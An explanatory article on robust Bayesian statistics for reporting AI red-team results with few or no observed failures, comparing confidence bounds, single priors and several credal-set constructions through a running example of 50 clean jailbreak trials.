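# Reporting rare AI failures with a range of priors: robust Bayesian analysis of small red-team samples

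## What a few clean red-team trials show

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find out whether people could make it do something its developer has ruled out, such as giving usable help with a weapon. A red team often has time for only a few dozen serious attempts, and against a well-defended model they may all fail. A reader's conclusions then depend partly on these results and partly on what the reader believed beforehand. Bayesian statistics expresses the earlier belief as a probability distribution and combines it with the results by a fixed rule. Statisticians developed robust Bayesian analysis for cases where nobody can defend a single starting distribution. It applies the same rule to a set of distributions and reports the lowest and highest answers.

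Suppose a red team makes 50 attempts on a new model and none succeeds. The developer counts the model as unacceptable if more than 1% of such attempts would succeed. How probable is it that the model is acceptable?

A *trial* is one independent attempt to make the model fail, which the red team scores as failure or no failure. The *failure rate*, written θ, is the unknown probability that a single trial of a stated kind ends in failure. The *threshold* is the failure rate above which the model is unacceptable, here 1%. A *clean result* is a set of trials with no failures.

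The words "of a stated kind" are needed because a failure rate depends on the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol as well as the model, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. For the same model, θ is higher when the red team is more skilled. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each one to the previous reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Even with trials counted this way, independence between them is an idealisation, but the arithmetic below assumes it.

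### The likelihood and the confidence bound

If each trial independently ends in failure with probability θ, the probability of no failures in 50 trials is (1 − θ)⁵⁰. This expression, as a function of θ, is the *likelihood* of the clean result. It equals 0.95 at a failure rate of 0.1%, 0.61 at 1%, 0.22 at 3% and 0.005 at 10%. So 50 clean trials come close to ruling out a failure rate of 10%, but they are much weaker evidence against a rate of 3%, three times the threshold, which would produce the same result more than one time in five.

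The textbook error bar, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless when no failures are observed, because the standard error is then zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows the interval collapsing to a single point in this case. Taken literally, that would mean 50 clean trials are enough to establish that the failure rate is exactly zero.

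The exact 95% upper *confidence bound* is the failure rate θ at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%; at any higher rate, a clean result would be even less likely. For 50 trials, solving (1 − θ)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. Taking logarithms gives a simpler approximation, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ when θ is small. The bound after n clean trials is therefore roughly 3/n, and this "rule of three" gives 6% for 50 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. Lowering the exact bound to the 1% threshold takes 299 clean trials.

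The 95% describes the procedure used to compute the bound. If many red teams each ran 50 trials and computed the bound in this way, at least 95% of their bounds would lie above the true failure rate θ, whatever that rate was. The theory doesn't give a probability that θ lies below the 5.8% computed by one particular team. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call reading the bound as a 95% probability the "fundamental confidence fallacy". They quote Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory, asking whether a computed interval holds the true value with the stated probability and replying that the answer is "obviously in the negative". The mistake is widespread, even among people with long experience, according to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

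A *credible* interval does have a stated probability of containing the unknown quantity. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that computing one requires further assumptions about how large that quantity is likely to be. These assumptions are called a prior.

### Three assessors, one clean result

The *prior* is the probability distribution over θ before the trials, and the *posterior* is the distribution after them. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The algebra is easiest when the prior belongs to the Beta family. A Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b are positive, has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). The likelihood of r failures in n trials is proportional to θ^r × (1 − θ)^(n−r). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + r,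 b + n − r) posterior. After a clean result, a stays the same and b grows by n. A Beta(a, b) prior therefore acts like data from a + b earlier trials with a failures.

Take three assessors who accept the same 50 trials and the same likelihood:

- Assessor A holds a Beta(1, 999) prior, as if from one failure in a thousand earlier trials.
- Assessor B holds the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which spreads probability evenly over every failure rate from 0 to 100%.
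- Assessor C holds a Beta(2, 18) prior, with a mean of 10%, as if from two failures in twenty.

| Assessor | Probability that θ is at most 1%, before any trial | After 50 clean trials | After 500 clean trials | Posterior mean of θ after 50 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | about 1 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.9% |
| C | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 2.9% |

After 50 clean trials, and with no errors in anyone's calculation, A is almost certain that the model is acceptable, B thinks it is somewhat more likely than not to be unacceptable, and C puts the odds that it is unacceptable at more than five to one.

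A's probability that the model is acceptable was already above 0.9999 before the first trial, so the red-team results added almost nothing to A's certainty. If the 50 trials had included one failure, A's probability would still have been 0.9997, while B's would have fallen to 0.09 and C's to 0.03.

The comparison between B and C is more surprising. C starts out more optimistic than B, with a prior mean of 10% against 50% and a slightly higher probability that the model is acceptable, but ends up more pessimistic. Most of B's prior probability is on failure rates above 10%, which 50 clean trials almost eliminate, so low rates receive a large share of the posterior probability. C's prior probability is mostly on rates between 2% and 20%, and the lower rates in that range remain fairly plausible after 50 clean trials.

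The posterior mean is also the probability that the next trial ends in failure. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) gives it as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate. The prior's weight, which measures its influence on the estimate, is (a + b)/(a + b + n). The paper's method fixes a + b at 2, so after 31 results only about 6% of the weight is on the prior. This is reassuring only to someone who accepts such a weak prior. After 50 trials, the weight on the prior is 4% for B, 29% for C and 95% for A.

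Statisticians have used A's prior, extreme as it may look, on a real problem. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe how Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out whether she really had the disorder, they needed the test's false-positive rate, and after consulting medical experts they gave it a Beta(1, 999) prior. The screening data outweighed that prior by 13 to 1, whereas with 50 red-team trials the same prior outweighs the data by 20 to 1.

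### No neutral starting point

B's uniform prior is appealing because it seems to add no information. After a clean result, it has the same effect on the bound as one extra clean trial. B's posterior probability that θ lies below x is 1 − (1 − x)⁵¹, where the confidence calculation has the exponent 50. B can therefore make a real probability statement, that θ is below 5.7% with probability 0.95. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, found the same one-trial difference for a nuclear reactor's protection system, whose software had to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. A 99% confidence bound at that level required 4,603 simulated demands without failure, and the uniform prior required 4,602.

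Someone who misreads the 5.8% bound as a probability has thus, in effect, unknowingly adopted B's prior. The corresponding figures are 0.29% for A and 6.7% for C. The uniform prior is also not the only one that could be considered neutral. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that among the common "non-informative" priors, only the uniform and one other, due to Zellner, agree with the rule of three. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), would raise B's 0.40 to nearly 0.7.

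Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analysis of this kind cannot be called objective when the accepted neutral priors differ so much. They add that such priors are usually not believable, because their symmetry puts half their probability on rates above 50%. They recommend using an honest informative prior instead. This is good advice for one assessor with good information, and it worked for the screening test, but it does not settle what to do when several assessors follow it and arrive at different priors, such as A's and C's.

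### Why informed people disagree about a new model

With a new model this can easily happen. A could point to a previous version with a long clean record and to safeguards that the developer has since strengthened. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives A some support. Between two models released six months apart, the time that experts needed to find a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) for biological misuse rose 40-fold. C could cite the same report, because the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. Neither finding is a failure rate per trial, so each can support a lower or higher estimate but cannot supply a number. Other companies' models do not settle the matter either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that when the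 research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions, the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, but less than $300 was enough to get past those of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5. An assessor will start near A if they expect the new model to resemble the first pair, and nearer C if they expect it to resemble the second. Even a predecessor's record is weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers have long used the failure history of old machinery to judge its replacement, but *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that applying this practice to software brings its own difficulties. A red team that invents a new attack also changes θ, in Kaur's terms, so a record compiled with older attacks may be a poor guide to its new value.

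### What more trials would do

More data would bring the three closer together. After 500 clean trials, their probabilities that the model is acceptable are about 1, 0.99 and 0.97, and for most purposes the choice between them no longer matters. The reactor's owners could rely on getting more data because they had a simulator that produced thousands of realistic demands. If each red-team trial takes a specialist a full day, 500 trials would take about two working years. The need for expert labour also keeps other specialised tests of language models small. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to build.

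The agreement also depends on the threshold. If the failure is serious enough that the developer sets the threshold at 0.1%, the same 500 clean trials give probabilities that the model is acceptable of 0.78 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.10 for C. That split is nearly as wide as the one after 50 trials at 1%. Each tenfold cut in the threshold requires roughly ten times as many trials, so the rarer the failure, the more testing it takes before the answer stops depending mainly on the prior. By Kaur's figures, bringing the 95% confidence bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

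The team that ran the 50 trials must decide which result to report. It could print the 5.8% bound, which needs no prior but doesn't give a probability that the model is acceptable. It could print one assessor's probability, which would be of little use to a reader who starts from another prior. Or it could print the full range of probabilities, from 0.15 to above 0.9999, along with the priors that produce it.

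## Credal sets and the range of posteriors

The range from 0.15 to above 0.9999 is a small example of a general calculation that starts from a *credal set*, the set of all priors that the analysis allows. Updating each prior on the trials with Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability for a claim. The smallest of these probabilities is the claim's *lower posterior probability*, the largest is its *upper posterior probability*, and the interval between them is the *posterior range*.

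### From a set of priors to a range

The analyst fixes the claim and the credal set before the trials. In the running example, the claim is that θ is at most 1%, and the set contains the priors of A, B and C. *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions* (Picard and Vander Wiel, 2017) calls a set incoherent if it is redrawn after a surprising result.

Each prior in the set then goes through Bayes' rule separately, with the same likelihood. For a prior with density π(θ), the posterior probability of the claim after 50 clean trials is a ratio of two integrals:

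If 50 independent red-team trials produce no failures, the posterior probability that the failure rate θ is at most 1%, under a prior density π, is ∫ (1 − θ)⁵⁰ π(θ) dθ over θ from 0 to 1%, divided by ∫ (1 − θ)⁵⁰ π(θ) dθ over θ from 0 to 100%.

The lower posterior probability is the infimum of this ratio over the credal set, and the upper is the supremum. With three priors, these are the smallest and largest values. Infimum and supremum are needed for infinite sets, where the ratio can get arbitrarily close to a limit that no single prior reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives updating each prior separately as the standard rule, excluding any prior that assigned zero probability to the observed results.

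| Quantity | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that θ is at most 1%, before any trial | 0.01 (B) | above 0.9999 (A) |
| The same, after 50 clean trials | 0.15 (C) | above 0.9999 (A) |
| The same, after 50 trials with one failure | 0.03 (C) | 0.9997 (A) |
| The same, after 500 clean trials | 0.97 (C) | about 1 (A) |
| Posterior mean of θ, after 50 clean trials | 0.1% (A) | 2.9% (C) |

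Prior B gives the lowest probability that the model is acceptable before the trials, and prior C gives the lowest afterwards. Because the data can change which prior is extreme, the analyst has to update all of them.

The range for a claim determines the range for its denial, because each assessor's two probabilities add up to 1. The probability that the model is unacceptable therefore runs from below 0.0001 to 0.85. The two end points are only a summary of the set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. After 50 clean trials, for example, the range would be the same without B.

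### Why mixtures leave the range unchanged

Suppose a fourth assessor, D, can't choose between the three priors and gives each a weight of one third, so that D's prior is a *mixture* of them. Including D, or anyone else with different weights, doesn't change the range.

It doesn't, because D's posterior is a mixture of the other three assessors' posteriors. Each prior implies a probability for the clean result, which is the average of (1 − θ)⁵⁰ over that prior. It is 0.95 for A, 0.020 for B and 0.073 for C. When D multiplies the mixed prior by the likelihood, each component becomes that assessor's posterior, times the old weight, times the probability of the clean result under that assessor's prior. If the old weights are wᵢ and the probabilities of the result are mᵢ, dividing by the total gives new weights of wᵢmᵢ / Σwⱼmⱼ, which add up to 1. These are 0.91 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.07 for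 C. D's probability that the model is acceptable is the average of the other three probabilities with these weights, which is 0.93.

A weighted average can't be below the smallest number being averaged or above the largest. Adding every possible mixture to the credal set therefore fills in the gap between 0.15 and 0.9999 without changing either endpoint. The analyst needs only the *extreme* priors, those that are not mixtures of others in the set, to compute the range.

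Results of this kind make much larger sets of priors manageable. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, studied an infinite class of priors close to a chosen one. A prior that differs from a scaled-down copy of the chosen prior on only one interval attains the upper end of the range, so finding that end requires maximising a function of just one variable.

The mixture argument applies to posterior probabilities and posterior means, but not to the spread of a posterior, since a mixture of A and C can be more spread out than either. It also does not apply to a set that the analyst defines by letting a and b in a Beta(a, b) prior vary between limits, because a Beta prior with intermediate parameters is not, in general, a mixture of the Beta priors at the corners. Checking only the corners may therefore not be enough for such a set.

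### Neighbouring quantities

A credible interval is one assessor's statement about θ. After the clean result, A's 95% credible interval runs from zero to 0.29%. The posterior range is an interval of probabilities for a claim. The range for acceptability runs from 0.15 to 0.9999, but no 95% or other probability is attached to that range. The claim that θ lies in A's credible interval also has a posterior range, since A gives it a probability of 0.95, B gives it 0.14 and C gives it 0.02.

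Much milder disagreement can also have a visible effect. In one example, Sivaganesan took a single normally distributed observation and a normal prior, and let a tenth of the prior's probability move elsewhere, as long as the prior kept its single peak in the same place. The probability of the nominal 95% interval stayed between 0.945 and 0.951 when the observation lay near that peak, but could be anything from 0.861 to 0.963 when it lay three times as far away.

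D's equal weights are an example of a *hyperprior*, a probability distribution over priors. A hyperprior turns the set back into a single prior, which gives a single answer, here 0.93. This is close to A's answer and well above 0.52, the plain average of the three assessors' probabilities, because A's prior predicted the clean result 13 times better than C's and nearly 50 times better than B's. The answer also depends heavily on A's initial weight. If D had given A's prior a weight of 10% and split the rest equally, the result would have been 0.76, and with 1% it would have been 0.34.

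People who disagree about θ will probably disagree about these weights too. Picard and Vander Wiel (2016) remark in *Imprecise Probability Methods for Weapons UQ* that experts who don't believe in precise priors won't believe in precise hyperpriors. But D has a point. The range gives C's 0.15 the same standing as A's 0.9999, even though the clean result surprised A much less than it surprised C. Anyone who wants the trials to count for or against the priors themselves needs some kind of weights.

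An informal check, in which the analyst tries two or three priors and reports whether the answer moved much, looks more like a credal-set analysis. Picard and Vander Wiel say that people who do sensitivity analysis usually work this way, and that it involves much less thought about which priors to include. In the running example, it can miss part of the range in two ways. An analyst who tries the uniform and Jeffreys priors, both supposedly neutral, gets 0.40 and nearly 0.7 and misses both ends. One who wants an optimistic and a pessimistic prior, and picks them by their means, will choose A at 0.1% and B at 50%. The resulting range runs from 0.40 upwards and leaves out C. Three priors make a proper credal set here only because the example stipulates that A, B and C, together with their mixtures, represent all the admissible views.

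Unlike the 5.8% confidence bound, the posterior range depends on the choice of priors and has no guaranteed error rate. If C leaves the panel, the lower end rises from 0.15 to 0.40, while the bound stays at 5.8%. If the true failure rate is 3%, which is unacceptable, about 22% of teams that run 50 trials will see no failures. Any of those teams that use this credal set will report an upper probability above 0.9999 that the model is acceptable.

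### One prior against sixteen

Picard and Vander Wiel work at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and their example is a real safety test. The laboratory dropped a 2.5 kg anvil on 25 detonators of one type, from heights between 45 and 90 cm, and 14 of them went off. The safety requirement was about much weaker impacts, such as a worker dropping a wrench, and was equivalent to a probability below one in a million that the anvil would set off a detonator when dropped from 5 cm. Testing that directly would have taken too many drops, so the analysts fitted a curve to the results and extrapolated to lower heights.

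The prior came from the scientist who was to run the experiment. From work with similar detonators, the scientist estimated that half would go off at a height of 70 cm, give or take a factor of 1.2. That height would be about twice the height at which one in ten went off, give or take a factor of 1.5. Picard and Vander Wiel first turned these four round numbers into a single prior and ran a million simulated draws from the posterior, which gave a probability of 0.452161 that the detonator met the requirement. They print all six decimals to show that a longer simulation would add more digits without reducing the uncertainty about the prior.

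They then built a credal set around the same opinion. The single prior put about 16% of its probability below the bottom of the scientist's interval for the 50% height and about 84% below the top. Nobody would insist on those exact figures, so the analysts allowed any prior of the same form that put between 5% and 25% below the bottom and between 75% and 95% below the top. They treated the ratio of the two heights in the same way. The endpoints of these ranges gave four corner priors for the 50% height and four for the ratio, and the 16 combinations gave posterior probabilities from 0.30 to 0.65.

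No theorem guaranteed that the extremes lay at the corners. In the longer 2016 version, Picard and Vander Wiel tried 32 more priors from the edges and the interior, and took the results as "soft confirmation" of the bounds. They also found that the posterior mean of the 50% height varied little across the same set, staying between 63 and 68 cm. The drops had covered those heights, whereas 5 cm was far outside the data.

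For the safety decision, the change from 0.45 to a range of 0.30 to 0.65 perhaps made little difference, because even 0.65 is far from assurance. Changing the curve mattered more. The first analysis used a probit curve, but a Weibull curve fitted the drops from 45 to 90 cm equally well. With the Weibull curve, the 16 priors gave a range of 0.01 to 0.07, which doesn't overlap with the first. Using a set of priors doesn't protect against a mistaken likelihood unless the analyst also varies the likelihood.

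### Two readings of the same set

The idea that a belief may not reduce to one number is older than the mathematics for handling it. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities can't be compared at all. The mathematician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities can only be placed within an interval. Readers usually credit Good with a "black box" picture, in which the mind contains a precise probability function that the person can access only indirectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, it is unclear whether Good thought the numbers in the box were real or used them as a calculating device.

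Good's letter *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971) sorts Bayesians by eleven questions of doctrine. He placed himself among those who work with inequalities but often assume sharp values for simplicity. He also accepted distributions over a prior's parameters as a convenient technique.

DeRoberts and Hartigan showed in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures* that Bayes' theorem turns a set of priors lying between a lower and an upper limit into a set of posteriors bounded in the same way. James Berger developed the approach into a research programme in the 1980s. In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, he defines the subject as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes an earlier and stronger statement by Berger, that an answer is good only if any reasonable model and prior would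 give approximately the same one. By that standard, no single probability for the red team's model is a good answer after 50 clean trials.

This sort of sensitivity analysis fits the view that one correct prior exists and the analyst knows it imperfectly. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who used sets of probability functions from the 1970s on, rejected that view. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes *imprecise* probabilities, where a definite number exists but nobody has measured it exactly, from *indeterminate* ones, where the belief itself doesn't single out a number. An indeterminate belief can be a considered judgment that the evidence would make any exact figure "unwarranted and arbitrary", not just a result of muddle or poor introspection. Levi's sets include all mixtures of their members, as possible ways to resolve the conflict between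 them. One drawback, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a mixture may not preserve an independence on which the original priors agree. If the failure rates of two models are unrelated under both A and C, someone torn between A and C will still treat a good result for one model as good news about the other.

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed the fullest theory of such sets, and its title made "imprecise" the general term for both of Levi's cases. Walley took Levi's side on the main question. He granted that readers could treat most of the book as a formal version of Bayesian sensitivity analysis, but did not recommend it.

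Levi uses a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg to show that the two views can lead to different behaviour. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". These preferences are inconsistent if a person has one definite probability for black, even one they can't state, because the first requires black to be less probable than red and the second requires it to be more probable. If the belief is indeterminate, with anything from 0 to 2/3 permissible for black, neither choice is ruled out and a person can reasonably make both.

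The posterior range is calculated the same way on either view, but its meaning changes. If one correct prior exists, the right probability is somewhere between 0.15 and 0.9999, and better questioning of experts could narrow the range without new trials. It also makes sense to ask which part of the range is more likely to contain the right probability. If belief is indeterminate, the whole range is the answer, and its midpoint has no special status. Only more evidence can then properly narrow the range, because narrowing it through further reflection would claim more precision than the existing evidence supports.

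A, B and C don't quite fit either account, because they are three people, each of whom may have definite beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one probability function, and A, B and C actually are such a committee. A more modest interpretation of the range in a published evaluation holds on both accounts. Any reader whose prior is in the set, or is a mixture of priors in the set, has a posterior probability within the range. Readers with other priors may fall outside it. For example, someone who started from a Beta(2, 1) prior, with a mean of 67%, would give the model a probability of only 0.10 of being acceptable after the same 50 clean trials.

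## How to draw up the set of priors

Anyone who publishes a posterior range must be able to defend the credal set behind it. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) describes two standards. Under the first, every prior in the set must be one that a sensible, informed person could hold. Under the second, individual priors can be absurd because only the behaviour of the whole set matters, such as whether it gives uninformative bounds before any data and updates at a reasonable speed as data arrive. The first two constructions below, and usually the third, are meant to meet the first standard, and the fourth is meant to meet the second.

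### A list of named priors

The simplest credal set is a finite list of priors, together with their mixtures. An example is the set of A, B and C, which gives a range of 0.15 to above 0.9999 after 50 clean trials.

Medical statisticians often use two priors. A sceptical prior treats a large difference between treatments as unlikely, and an enthusiastic prior assumes that the new treatment is better. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains how to use them to decide whether to end a trial early. The investigators stop for success if the data would persuade even someone who held the sceptical prior, and give up if the data would discourage even someone who held the enthusiastic prior.

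Each prior on the list should come with reasons. For example, the trial protocol *Reduced anticoagulation targets in extracorporeal life support (RATE)* uses a sceptical prior for mortality that assumes 38% of patients die under usual care and gives only a 10% probability that the new regime lowers this by more than five percentage points. Readers who think 10% is too low or too high can see which assumption to dispute.

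A similar rule would work for a red team. Suppose that before testing, the sceptic gives the model a 10% chance of being acceptable, the enthusiast gives it 90%, and both priors have the form Beta(1, b). The prior probability that θ is at most 1% is 1 − 0.99^b, so b is about 10.5 for the sceptic and 229 for the enthusiast. Fifty clean trials add 50 to each b, and the probability that the model is acceptable then ranges from 0.46 to 0.94. This range depends heavily on the Beta(1, b) form, because many other priors also give the model a 10% chance, and a set containing all of them would produce a wider range.

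The set can include a sceptic's prior that nobody actually holds. Kass and Greenhouse (1989), in *Comment*, imagine a cautious but reasonable sceptic, write down what that person would believe, and ask whether any reasonable person could believe it. They present this as simpler than choosing a panel of experts and formally eliciting their beliefs. Any list of priors can still leave out a view that matters, and the omission will not show up in the calculation.

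### A box of Beta parameters

A box is a set of Beta(a, b) priors whose parameters vary between limits. The limits are easiest to describe in terms of the prior mean, t = a/(a + b), and the prior's strength, s = a + b. Prior A has t = 0.1% and s = 1,000, while prior C has t = 10% and s = 20. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, gives Peter Walley's general form, which includes all priors Beta(st, s(1 − t)) with s₁ ≤ s ≤ s₂ and t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂. After n trials with no failures, each prior is updated to Beta(st, s(1 − t) + n).

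Suppose the set contains every prior with a mean t from 1% to 10% and a strength s from 2 to 20. For any fixed s, a higher t makes the model less likely to be acceptable, so the analyst only has to search along the edges t = 1% and t = 10%. In this example, both extremes are at corners. After 50 clean trials, the lowest probability that the model is acceptable is 0.15, from C's prior (t = 10%, s = 20), and the highest is 0.99, from the prior with t = 1% and s = 2.

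That second prior, Beta(0.02, 1.98), puts 93% of its probability on failure rates below 1%. Its mean is still 1% because it also allows a small chance of very high rates. Fifty trials without a failure nearly rule out those high rates, so the expected failure rate falls from 1% to 0.04%. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes the same problem in engineering, for faults that disable several redundant components at once, where many of the counts are zero. It combines expert limits on the prior means with the conventional choice s = 2, and finds that the zero counts pull the estimates much too close to zero. In the red-team example, fixing s at 2 would leave a range of 0.88 to 0.99, which looks reassuring but comes mostly from the choice of s. Letting s vary as well as t avoids this. It also widens the range when the observed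 rate falls outside the limits on t, which is a useful warning that the prior and the data conflict.

A box includes every combination of t and s within its limits. The smallest box that holds A, B and C runs from 0.1% to 50% in t and from 2 to 1,000 in s, so it includes Beta(500, 500), the prior of someone almost certain that about half of all attacks succeed. None of the three represents that belief, but including this prior reduces the lower posterior probability to practically zero.

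### One trusted prior and a share of doubt

An analyst often mostly believes one prior but has some doubt about it. The ε-contamination set expresses that doubt as a number, ε. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, write the set as all priors of the form π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where π₀ is the base prior, ε is the amount of error the analyst thinks possible in it, and q is the contamination. In the version that Sivaganesan traces to Peter Huber in 1973, q can be any distribution.

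The lower bound has a short derivation. Let m be the probability of the clean result under the base prior, and p the base prior's posterior probability that the model is acceptable. As with any mixture, Bayes' rule gives the base part a weight proportional to (1 − ε)m. It gives the contamination a weight proportional to ε times the average of (1 − θ)⁵⁰ over q. Someone who wants the lowest possible answer will put none of q at or below 1%, where it would count in the model's favour. They will also want q to predict the clean result as well as possible, so that it keeps its weight. Since (1 − θ)⁵⁰ falls as θ rises, the worst q sits just above 1%, where a clean result has a probability of about 0.605. The lower posterior probability is therefore

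(1 − ε)mp / [(1 − ε)m + 0.605ε].

For A's prior, m is 0.952 and p is almost exactly 1. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a lower value of 0.857/(0.857 + 0.061), or 0.93. Before testing, the lower value was 0.90, because the worst q put the entire contaminating 10% of the probability on unacceptable rates. Fifty clean trials raise it so little because a model that fails just over 1% of the time would pass them all nearly two-thirds as often as A expects this model to. The upper value is above 0.9999 both before and after testing.

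The set responds much more strongly to failures. If one of the 50 trials had failed, the worst q would be at 2%, the observed rate, and the lower probability would drop to 0.52. A's prior alone would still have given 0.9997, so allowing 10% doubt about a confident prior is enough to stop it from overriding a surprising result.

Letting q be any distribution allows for more doubt than most people have, since q could then put all its probability on a failure rate of exactly 1.001%, which nobody suspects. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, work out the ranges when q must have a single peak. In the running example, if q's density never increases with θ, the worst q is uniform from zero to a little under 3%, and the lower probability rises from 0.93 to 0.97.

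The base prior matters more than the shape of q. If B's uniform prior is the base, the same ε of 0.1 gives a range of 0.09 to 0.91, because that prior assigned such a low probability to the clean result that almost any contamination outweighs it. This construction suits an analyst who has good evidence for the base prior. Without that evidence, it will make the base prior look better supported than it is.

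Setting ε slightly above one half removes the need to trust the base. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, shows that the conclusions are then also seldom misleading whatever the true failure rate, which is the kind of guarantee that confidence bounds offer. The priors in so large a set need not be plausible to anyone. However, the range of probabilities narrows very slowly as trials accumulate. With a uniform base and ε = 0.5, the range is 0.01 to 0.99 after 50 clean trials, and the lower probability reaches 0.95 only after about 980. The confidence bound needed 299 clean trials to reach the threshold.

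### Walley's near-ignorance model

The fourth construction is meant to represent having no initial opinion about θ. Walley (1996) introduced it for problems like guessing the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are unknown. With only two outcomes, it is a box in which s is fixed and t can take any value between 0 and 1. Before any trial, the probability that the model is acceptable and the probability that the first trial fails both range from 0 to 1.

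After r failures in n trials, the probability that the next trial fails ranges from r/(n + s) to (r + s)/(n + s). The upper end is the failure rate the record would show with s more trials, all failures. After 50 trials with no failures, the range is 0 to 3.8% with s = 2 and 0 to 2.0% with s = 1. After the same 50 trials, the probability that θ is at most 1% ranges from 0.09 to 1 with s = 2 and from 0.39 to 1 with s = 1.

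Walley's main argument for the near-ignorance model is that its answers don't depend on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Suppose a red team splits failures into partial and complete ones, and sees neither in 50 trials. A uniform prior over the two outcomes "failure" and "no failure" gives a probability of 1/52, or 1.9%, that the next trial fails in some way. A uniform prior over the three outcomes gives 2/53, or 3.8%, so splitting failures into two kinds roughly doubles the estimated risk with no new evidence. The near-ignorance model with s = 2 gives a range of 0 to 3.8% whether there are two outcomes or three.

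A set of priors that assumes nothing about θ would have to contain every prior, and the range would then stay at 0 to 1 however many trials passed without a failure. Fixing s lets the range narrow as trials accumulate, so the results depend a good deal on its value.

### The dispute over s

The constant s sets the speed of learning. Bernard explains it as the number of trials needed to halve the gap between the lower and upper probability that the next trial fails. If s is close to zero, a single clean trial makes it practically certain under the model that no failure will ever occur. If s is very large, the trials barely change the probabilities. Most of the debate has been about whether to set s to 1 or 2.

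The case for setting s to at least 1 comes from classical statistics. With s = 1, the most pessimistic posterior after 50 clean trials is Beta(1, 50), and its 95% point is 5.8%, which equals the confidence bound. Every prior in the set then gives a probability of at least 0.95 that θ is below 5.8%. Anyone who accepts this set can therefore read the bound as a probability, which was a fallacy when the bound stood alone. Walley proved that such one-sided conclusions stay valid under a wide class of rules for deciding when to stop testing. These conclusions also cover the usual neutral priors, though B's 0.40 is barely above the lower end of 0.39.

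Bernard's arguments for s = 2 come mainly from problems with many categories, where a smaller value leaves out some reasonable alternatives. For a red team, the strongest reason to use s = 2 may be to include assessors like C, whose posterior probability of 0.15 is inside the range for s = 2 but well outside the range for s = 1. A near-ignorance set contains only weak priors, so it doesn't necessarily cover everyone's informed opinion. An assessor with solid evidence of a high failure rate can have a posterior probability below the set's whole range.

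The engineers' complaint that s = 2 learns too fast from zero counts concerns a different use of the model, in which t has informative limits. When t can take any value and no failures have been observed, the lower end of the range for the probability of failure on the next trial is zero for every s. A larger s only raises the upper end, which makes the report more cautious.

The more cautious choice of s requires more trials. To raise the lower probability of acceptability to 0.95, a team needs 299 clean trials with s = 1 and 472 with s = 2. If each trial takes a specialist a day, choosing s = 2 adds more than eight months of work. In 2006, Bernard called the choice of s unsettled and hoped for a new principle that would put an upper limit on it. Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, instead used a nonparametric method that gives lower and upper probabilities for a future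 observation. Until the choice is settled, a report can print the values for both s = 1 and s = 2.

The table shows what each construction yields for the running example.

| Credal set | Probability that θ is at most 1%, before any trial | After 50 clean trials | After 50 trials with one failure | Probability that the next trial fails, after 50 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
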